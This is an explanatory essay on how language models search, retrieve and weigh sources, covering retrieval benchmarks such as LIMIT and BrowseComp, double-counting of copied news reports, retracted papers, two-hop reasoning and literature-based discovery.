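Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with exactly two correct profiles. The correct pairs include nearly every possible pairing within a group of 46 profiles. Leading single-vector systems placed 3.3% to 18.9% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results, while BM25 placed 93.6% there. In a version with only the 46 profiles, the best single-vector system ranked 54.3% of the correct profiles in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chatbot model that could read all 46 profiles at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

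Vector length probably doesn't cause these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles if a program can adjust the vectors directly, and the systems they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They used the known answers to calculate the best possible vector for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors could retrieve over 95% of the relevant documents, while the encoders' own vectors often retrieved less than a quarter and rarely more than half. Extra training let one encoder retrieve 98% of the relevant documents for the training questions on a set of difficult tasks, but only 25% for new questions. The main exception among the 20 datasets was one on Covid-19, with a median of 529 relevant documents per question, where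 vector length may well matter. Vector length is therefore more likely to be a problem for a scientist who wants every paper on a subject than for someone looking for one fact.

Other methods avoid some of these failures. A multi-vector system keeps a vector for each token, so it can match individual words in the question to words in the document. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports that such a system ranked 91.4% of the correct profiles in the top two on the small version of LIMIT. Keyword search also does well on LIMIT, because the questions repeat the profiles' exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms, the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by nearly 90%. On realistic research questions, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that BM25 found fewer relevant documents than a modern vector system. Combining keyword and vector search makes sense, since each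 finds documents that the other misses. A slower model can then reread the combined results and put the best first, but it can't recover a document that neither search found.

### Agents that search the web

A search agent is a model that chooses what to look up next. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a typical setup. The model writes out its reasoning and then requests either a search or a page. A search returns five results with an extract of up to 512 tokens from each, and a page request returns the whole document. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. This continues until the model answers, its input is full, or it reaches a limit, which in their study was 128 turns or 150 minutes.

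An agent that searches repeatedly has an advantage over a single search because it can use one result to choose the next search. To find out where the architect of a library went to school, it can search for the library, learn the architect's name, and then search for that name. This can work even if no single passage mentions both the library and the school.

### How much search adds

Search helps most with facts that a model has not retained. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, giving a small Llama model the right Wikipedia article raised its score on obscure questions from 7.4% to 65.9%. The researchers supplied the article, so the 65.9% does not reflect the difficulty of finding it. If a search found the right article for 80% of the questions, and the model did no better than before on the rest, the model would score about 54%.

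Liu and Zhu measured how much finding the evidence helps models in real searches. They ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. For each question, people had marked the documents that contain enough information to answer it. When different models tried the same question, those that found such a document usually answered correctly, while those that didn't find one were almost never right. The models evidently couldn't answer many of these questions from memory.

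Searching can also make an answer worse. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) gives an example in which a question assumed that the retired American athlete Bo Jackson still played for a professional team. Without search, the model Kimi K2.5 noticed the mistake and declined to answer, but with search it no longer did. This single example doesn't show how often search has this effect.

### Scores on BrowseComp

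The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to check. They confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't answer them. Many questions list five or more clues that the answer must fit.

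Scores have risen quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* with those from two collections of published results, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* and Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*.

| System | BrowseComp score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 49.7% | Wizwand, November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | Wizwand, November 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Wizwand, November 2025 |
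| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Steel.dev, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | Steel.dev, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |

Small differences between the top scores mean little, because the score depends on the search setup as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% working alone and 88.5% when several copies worked together. OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%, but Steel.dev also lists it at 92.2%. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested models with different search services and numbers of searches. Its best result was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%, which is wider than the gaps between the leading models.

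Part of the rise may also come from leaked answers. According to *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. Newer tests can be much harder for the same model. Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% on BrowseComp-Plus in Liu and Zhu's tests. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 34.0% for the same model on LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 test. The questions and setups differ, so the gap may not be due to leaked answers.

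All these tests leave out questions that nobody has answered, because grading an agent requires a known answer. Tests with a fixed collection can be stricter still. *CORE* (2026) describes one that keeps a question only if the collection supports every step towards the answer. Real users don't know in advance whether an answer exists. A historian asking about a lost manuscript may need to hear that no catalogue mentions it, and a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp doesn't indicate how reliably an agent would say so. The tests also reward a single short answer, so they barely measure how well an agent finds everything relevant to a broad question.

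### Why searches fail

Agents often fail because they don't know what to search for. Someone repairing an old loom may be able to describe the broken part but not name it, which makes a manual that uses only the name hard to find. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on the BrowseComp benchmark to agents that never found a reliable direction for their search. On the GAIA benchmark, the share was only about 6%, and more of the failures came when agents combined their findings.

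The share also depends on how researchers classify failures. Liu and Zhu found that five of their six models never retrieved a decisive document for 52% to 64% of the questions they got wrong. In the rest, the model found such a document but still didn't give the right answer. Liang and colleagues studied 1,243 failed searches and found that the most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling the candidate answers. They included only failures whose cause a person could identify from the record of the search, so their figure can't be compared directly with the others.

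Some agents give up too soon. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that had to find mutations in a particular gene linked to protein deposits in the brain. When the first page of results contained no direct match, the agent concluded that no evidence existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a relevant paper exists, and a search would find it 60% of the time if it does. After one failed search, the chance that the paper exists is still 29%. A second failed search lowers this to 14%, if it is equally good and doesn't miss papers for the same reasons as the first.

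Some AI systems keep searching long after it has stopped helping. In Liu and Zhu's study, successful attempts usually found their evidence early and ended soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones went on much longer without finding what was missing. Better queries seem to matter more than additional ones. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches per question and answered 74.1% correctly, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33 and answered 38.0% correctly.

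The order of the results can also determine what an agent finds. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports that shopping agents often compared only a few visible products before saying they had searched enough. A seller could exploit this by paying for a place near the top. Agents also can't read pages behind paywalls or on sites that block them. Tests that use a fixed collection of documents avoid this problem, because the agent can open every one.

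### Losing details in long inputs

An agent's input grows with every search. In Liu and Zhu's tests, it typically reached 52,000 to 86,000 tokens by the end of an attempt. One model, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer in 38% of its attempts, mostly because its input had reached the maximum length.

Models can also overlook or confuse details well before their input reaches its maximum length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents of different lengths. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented answers more often, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%.

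The decline can be sudden. *ATLAS* (2026) found that GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 to 7.0 when the input doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The decline also depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), models remained fairly good at recalling information as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but they became steadily worse at following a series of changes. An agent might therefore be able to find any one sale of a house in a long set of records and still name the wrong current owner, because missing a single sale in the series can make the answer wrong.

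The newest models recall details from much longer inputs. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right one among eight similar items in inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures recall, which was the ability that held up best in *LEAPS*. When Astra's input fills up during programming work, it can keep notes and search the earlier text, so retrieval can also help a model keep track of its own work.

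Even if models can take longer inputs, they will still need search to select what they read. A million tokens is about eight average books, and the indexed web holds roughly 510 million times as much text.

### Whether search makes stored knowledge unnecessary

A small model that reasons well might be enough if it can look up facts. A model needs many parameters and much repetition to store rare facts, while a search index can include a new document as soon as someone adds it. Results from Lin and colleagues support this. Their small model, given the right article, did far better than a model 50 times its size did from memory on a similar set of questions. Small models can also learn to search. Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp* lists scores of 24% to 31% for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best of these, MiroThinker 8B, narrowly beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

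However, a model needs some knowledge to choose a search. Liu and Zhu gave all six models the same search tool and the same collection. On average, the three largest retrieved 75% to 79% of the decisive documents and answered 69% to 74% of the questions correctly, while the three smaller models retrieved 52% to 64% and answered 38% to 55%. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a general model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to only 4.4% of the same questions, rising to 7.7% after training with feedback on its searches.

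This comparison doesn't prove that stored knowledge caused the difference, because the larger models may also reason better or have had more practice at searching. Larger models don't always do better either, since one with 35 billion parameters beat one with about 120 billion by 17 points. A better experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one without text about a certain subject, and give both the same search tool. If the model without that text could ask equally good questions after reading a few introductory pages, stored knowledge would matter much less than it seems to now.

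For now, small models with search are well suited to questions that name their subject, such as how deep a particular well is. Larger models have an advantage when the question gives only indirect clues. Remembering a fact also takes much less computation than searching for it. GLM 5.1 typically had about 52,000 tokens in its input by the time it answered a single question, and it would have to repeat most of that work for the next question unless somebody had saved the results.

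Developers could reasonably have models retain common knowledge and look up the rest, but it isn't always clear which rare facts a model can do without. An engineer who remembers that a county surveyed its wells in the 1960s knows to ask for the survey, while a model that lacks this fact can find the survey only if something else leads it to look. Background knowledge also helps a model judge whether a document it finds is right.

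## Checking whether what was read is true

A search can return a correct document or a mistaken one, and the two often look alike. To judge which is which, a model can use only what it learned from other text, signs of reliability in the document, and anything else it can look up or test. It has no separate list of true statements to compare them with.

### What training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what documents say, whether or not they are right. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pages naming Australia's capital say Canberra and 10 say Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability $p$ and Sydney the rest, its average penalty is

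$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 0.9, so a well-trained model reproduces the split between the pages.

The model can lower its penalty further by learning which kinds of page make the mistake more often. Suppose half the pages are reference works and half are forum posts, and that 98% of the reference works and 82% of the forum posts give Canberra as the capital. A model that uses a separate probability for each kind of page reduces its average penalty from 0.325 to 0.285. It has learned that the two kinds of page differ without being told which city is the capital. Developers can then train it to answer the way reference works do. This doesn't help when careful pages make the same mistake as careless ones.

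A document's date is another useful signal, since a 1985 survey of wells may correct a report from the 1960s. Internal consistency is also useful. If a report lists a well as 212 feet deep with its pump at 300 feet, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Agreement between documents can be stronger evidence than either of these, but only if the documents don't all depend on the same source.

### One review on three websites

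In *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, Kumari gives an example of false agreement. A technology website tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second website uses the summary in a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide. An AI assistant that later searches for the gadget finds three websites that agree because they all rely on the same review.

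Suppose the review says the battery lasts ten hours. A reader initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and this kind of test is right 80% of the time. One test that supports the claim raises the odds that it is true from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent tests that supported it would raise them to $4^3 = 64$ to 1, or 98%. But only one website tested the battery, so the correct odds are 4 to 1. If the third website had run its own test and got the same result, the odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%.

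Copying is also common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the near-copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication, in which one outlet licenses another's article. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample.

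Metales and colleagues tested whether models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. They showed the models false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't check the claims against anything they knew. In one version, the researchers included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of a single news agency story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

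| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models counted copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three was too small to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero doesn't show that it interpreted the note correctly, because a model that did should have accepted the claims about as often as it did after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it seems to have interpreted the note as a warning.

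### Tracing reports to their origin

Removing the copies before the model sees them works better. Metales and colleagues grouped articles that seemed to share an origin and showed the model only the earliest in each group. They tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

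This depends on recognising the copies. Comparing sequences of words caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. This test caught most of the machine rewrites, but only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

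A rule that requires two independent sources is surprisingly easy to defeat. If a program recognises 92% of copies and somebody publishes ten, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\%$$

A copy that goes undetected counts as a second source. Two outlets that agree to publish the same lie in their own words are even harder to catch, because neither has copied the other. Even a small amount of planted text can affect a model.

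Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Three reporters at one press conference all depend on the same speaker, but one may correct something another misheard. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If the errors in $k$ reports follow a normal distribution with equal spread, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the reports are worth

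$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth one and a half.

Shao and colleagues then tested the common advice to count each source only once. They gave four models problems with two sources, three reports from each, and enough information to calculate the exact answer. When the errors in the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly exact probabilities without the advice. With the advice, they ignored four useful reports out of six, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The advice made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when each source's reports were identical. A system therefore needs to know how reports depend on each other, but real web pages seldom include that information.

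### When a page contradicts the model

When a page contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually repeats what the page says. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the user told Claude and GPT-5.5 that a new source disagreed with an answer they had already given, they followed the source about 85% of the time. All five models in the study were less likely to follow the contradicting text when the question was about a well-known subject.

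Following the false sentence was sometimes reasonable. Some questions were obscure, so a model may not have known the answer and had only the sentence to rely on. The setup also resembled a reading exercise, in which the user normally wants the answer given in the text. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

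Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, took 86 exam questions in health, economics and psychology that five leading models each already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a document arguing for a wrong answer. When shown these documents, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of the models' explanations to the user mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning considerably more often than in their explanations.

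In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They therefore warned users least often about the errors users are least likely to notice. The models also rated the documents' plausibility, and experts in each subject might have ranked them differently.

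According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models are also more likely to follow a false claim when it seems to come from a credible source, especially when it is presented as the official result of a lookup tool. Trusting a lookup tool is reasonable if it is reliable, but it may be returning text from a bad web page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they already found it plausible. A web page that repeats a model's misconception can therefore reinforce it.

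Models can also give too little weight to what they read. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models were least likely to change their answers in response to a text when the facts change over time or are disputed. A recent page is especially useful for facts that change, such as who holds an office, so a model that searches for one can still give an outdated answer.

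### When two pages disagree

When two pages contradict each other, a model can weigh them by who published them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, organisation or place. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

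Repetition reversed this preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government agency's, although the second copy added no information. Attributing a single table to two social media users had much less effect, and the models still favoured the agency's. Repeating the text seems to have mattered more than the number of people behind it.

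The results of Metales and colleagues don't entirely fit this explanation. Llama 3.2 accepted three identical reports 71% of the time when they came from three outlets, but never when all three came from the same outlet. The two experiments presented the evidence differently, and neither included the newest models, so it isn't clear how general either pattern is.

Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Extra training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. In all their tests, the models chose between answer options without first reasoning in writing. An assistant that can reason, or open the agency's own records, may do better.

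### Audits of AI answers about the news

Even if an assistant finds a correct page, it may report the contents wrongly or cite a different page. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested for such errors in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

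AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

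The 45% can include accurate answers that cite the wrong page, so it doesn't measure how many answers were false. Readers still can't confirm those answers from the pages cited. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how other companies' products handled their own industry's work. EBU and BBC say that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the results aren't directly comparable. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that Polish researchers repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026.

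Asking an assistant the same question in different words may not be an independent check either. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank IPPR of more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in response to 100 news questions. On average, 34% of each tool's links to news sites went to a single outlet. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity linked most often to the BBC, while ChatGPT and Gemini linked most often to The Guardian. Asking a second assistant might therefore bring in another outlet, but both outlets could have used the same agency report.

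### Retracted papers

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. A journal may retract a scientific paper, or withdraw it after publication, but copies of the original stay online and other researchers may continue to cite it. A model trained on those copies may have learned the finding without learning of the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. For 125 of the papers, no model recognised the retraction.

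When Thelwall asked about ordinary papers in the same way, the models wrongly called them retracted in only about 0.06% of the answers he could classify. But most papers are not retracted, so even this low rate matters. If one paper in a thousand is retracted, a model with these average rates would correctly flag one or two papers in 10,000 and wrongly flag about six, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. The models also invented detailed retraction notices for papers that no journal had withdrawn.

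Searching for the notice is a much better method, because models seem to handle retraction notices well once they have them. For *Retractions Revisited* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 sorted 16,663 notices by whether they described fraud, and disagreed on only 297. Both could still be wrong where they agreed, since two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The process identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. Papers are also retracted for other reasons, including honest error and plagiarism, and a plagiarised result may still be true.

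### Findings that fail to replicate

Many unreliable findings are never retracted, because nobody did anything wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ones and give a false positive for 5% of the others. They will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. The papers may all be equally careful, and a model can't tell which findings are false just by reading the papers.

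Replication, or repeating the experiment, helps a great deal. If other researchers repeat all 125 experiments with the same accuracy, they will confirm 64 of the true findings and about two of the false ones, so only about 3% of the confirmed findings will be wrong.

A failed replication is harder to interpret. In this example, 16 true findings and about 43 false ones fail the second test, so a finding that fails still has a 27% chance of being true. The researchers repeating the experiment may also lack a skill that the paper doesn't describe, as Western laboratories did with the Moscow sapphire measurements. A model that treated each failed attempt as proof that the finding was false would have rejected those measurements, which the Glasgow group later reproduced.

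### How checking differs between fields

Mathematics is the easiest field to check by machine. If somebody writes a proof in a formal language, a program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Programs are also easy to check, because a computer can run them on test cases, but a program that passes every test may fail on an input that nobody tried. Because these checks are automatic and take little computing power, developers can also use them to train models directly on such tasks.

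Checking a laboratory claim usually requires an experiment, which can take months and demand equipment and skill. A model can check the arithmetic in a paper or find a table that contradicts the abstract, but it can't determine from the text whether a sample was contaminated. Models can also report too many faults. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal. He checked some of the reported errors by hand in 30 articles and found only two that might have been serious.

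Historical claims can seldom be checked with a new test, because nobody can rerun an event. Historians ask who wrote a document, when, for what purpose, and whether the writer saw what happened or copied an earlier account. Testimony raises similar questions. A model can help compare many accounts, but the evidence that would settle a question may no longer exist, or may be in an archive that nobody has scanned.

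Automated fact-checking is an attempt to extend machine checking to ordinary claims. Typically, a program gathers evidence about a claim and a language model decides whether to accept the claim. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated stream of news in which a quarter of the claims were false and each false claim had ten copies. With detected copies removed, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 67% of the true claims and 47% of the false ones. This lowered the share of false claims from 25% to 19%, but discarded a third of the true ones.

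This test was hard because many of the claims concerned invented people and the model could not search for more evidence. A fact-checker with web access should do better on claims it can check against an original source, such as a court ruling or an official statistic. If a claim rests on one person's word, more searching may only find more copies of the same claim.

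## Combining facts from different sources

Two accurate documents can together support a conclusion that neither contains. If nobody reads both, the conclusion may go unnoticed for years, even though both documents are public. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known example concerned fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold.

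### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

One group of medical papers reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous. Another group suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson put the two together and proposed that fish oil might help these patients, a hypothesis he believed nobody had published. In 1987 he compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that would have led a doctor from one group to the other.

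In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. According to Swanson, they concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the narrowing of blood vessels. The trial was small, and the researchers' stated reason for it was that the fatty acids in fish oil improve how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. They could easily have had that idea without reading Swanson, so the result supports his hypothesis but doesn't show that his method led anyone to it.

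### Why the method produces so many false links

Swanson's reasoning became the basis of a method called literature-based discovery. A program starts with a disease and collects the bodily changes that papers connect with it. It then looks for substances that other papers connect with those changes, and discards any that already appear in papers about the disease.

Simple versions treat two terms as connected if they often appear in the same papers, which reveals little about how they are related. A substance that thickens the blood would also be linked to viscosity, but it would probably make Raynaud's worse.

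The number of chains also grows very quickly. If papers connect a disease with 200 bodily changes, and each change with 500 substances, there are 100,000 chains. If ten of them lead to a useful treatment, a filter that keeps nine of those and rejects 99% of the rest will still leave about 1,000 useless chains.

Even when both links are real, the combined effect may be too small to matter. If A is related to C only through B, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

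$$r_{AC} = r_{AB} \times r_{BC}$$

Two correlations of 0.3 therefore produce one of only 0.09. A study with about 85 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but it would need nearly 1,000 people to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.09.

A language model can filter the chains much better than a program that counts words, because it can read whether a substance raises or lowers viscosity. But the world's roughly 180 million scholarly papers form about 16 quadrillion pairs, which is too many to compare, so a model needs some way to choose which papers to consider together. A model trained on both papers in a pair might make the connection from memory.

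### Joining facts that a model learned separately

Suppose someone asks a model who was married to the performer of the song "Imagine". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed it, and then that Lennon was married to Yoko Ono. If it writes out the first step, Lennon's name becomes part of its input, and it only has to recall who was married to him.

If the model has to answer immediately, both steps must happen inside it. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. An earlier layer has to find Lennon's name so that a later one can use it to find Ono's. If the model has stored who Lennon married only in the early layers and who performed the song only in the later ones, it finds his name too late to use it.

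Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts they could not have seen before. They invented 693 chains, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the combined question asks where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the chains, the training text included both the separate facts and the combined question, so that models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The researchers gave every question and answer in 30 different wordings, then asked four models, including GPT-4o, the combined questions they had held back.

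The models recalled the separate facts and usually answered the combined questions correctly when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to correct the order in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters stored the facts, by training its lower layers on the marriages and its upper layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect if order was never the main problem. If the model had stored facts in random layers, about half the chains should already have been in the right order, and the model should have answered about half the questions. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse's name didn't help either.

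Models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers put both in the input with the facts from ten other chains. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a shared document lets the model learn a direct association between Russ and Showing, so it doesn't need to combine the two facts. That wouldn't help with undiscovered public knowledge, because no document contains both facts.

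In another experiment, only one of the two facts was new. For example, the researchers taught the Llama model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked what year that language was released. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out its reasoning. It would have answered about 64% if it could always combine two facts it knew, so it seems to have missed about two thirds of the questions for which it knew both facts. Still, the 20% shows that models can combine separately learned facts internally, since no earlier text could have contained the answers.

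Balesni and colleagues couldn't fully explain why one real fact made such a difference. Their main hypothesis about the failures is that a model learns the linking name in two separate roles. In "Russ is married to Hay", Hay is the answer, while in "Hay was born in Showing", Hay is the starting point. The model may represent the name differently in each role, so the representation it retrieves in the first step doesn't work as the start of the second. Like the reversal curse, this would mean that a model's access to a fact depends on how the training text presented it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises other studies that similarly found that models often retrieved the linking name but did not use it in their later layers.

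The gap between immediate answers and written reasoning may be shrinking as models grow. Balesni and colleagues saw signs of this on questions about real people and places, although larger models may just have memorised more of the combined answers. Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, so the limit now matters less for questions like the one about "Imagine".

It matters more for discovery, because a question like that one already specifies which facts to combine. Nobody gave Swanson a question that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's. Written reasoning helps a model follow a chain once it has started, but a model reading about fish oil would have to think of Raynaud's before it could write anything about the connection.

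### Why models made so few discoveries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

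Models contain less knowledge than the question implies, since they retain little of the rare material in their training text. People may also notice fewer connections than it implies. Millions of people looked at maps of the Atlantic coasts without thinking of continental drift, and farmers bred animals selectively for centuries before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection. Still, a large model contains some information about far more subjects than any specialist knows, so it is reasonable to expect it to find some connections that specialists have missed.

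The experiments on combined questions provide part of the answer, because they show that a model can know two facts and fail to connect them. But the same models did well once they could write out the steps, so if weak internal connections were the only obstacle, giving a model the right papers and asking it to reason about them should have produced many discoveries.

Training also does little to encourage models to look for connections that nobody asked about. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that AI developers were producing "overly compliant helpers" that fill gaps between known facts, according to a report on Slashdot. He thought a scientific breakthrough would require a system to question its own training data and ask unexpected questions. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have written, and later training mostly rewards it for completing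 tasks people set. A user who wants a summary of a paper on fish oil would probably be annoyed to get 30 speculative links to diseases as well. Developers can test this explanation by instructing models to search for new connections and paying for the computing.

A proposed connection then needs testing. A model that suggested 1,000 treatments would leave doctors with 1,000 trials to run, and most would fail. This may be one reason AI systems have made faster progress in mathematics, where checking takes much less work.

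Models may also have made discoveries that nobody noticed. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen joked that they had, and that "we just haven't asked them", though by 2025 he was less sure. His idea is almost impossible to test, because a useful suggestion in a private chat leaves no public record and looks just like a bad one until somebody follows it up. The idea would be more convincing if researchers searched old chats and found suggestions that later work had confirmed.

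### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

People who claim that AI has made a discovery can easily confuse finding an existing result with producing a new one. This happened in October 2025 with problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them when he died in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom had started collecting the problems in 2023 because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten.

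Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post that has since disappeared that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom's website listed them as open only because he didn't know about those papers.

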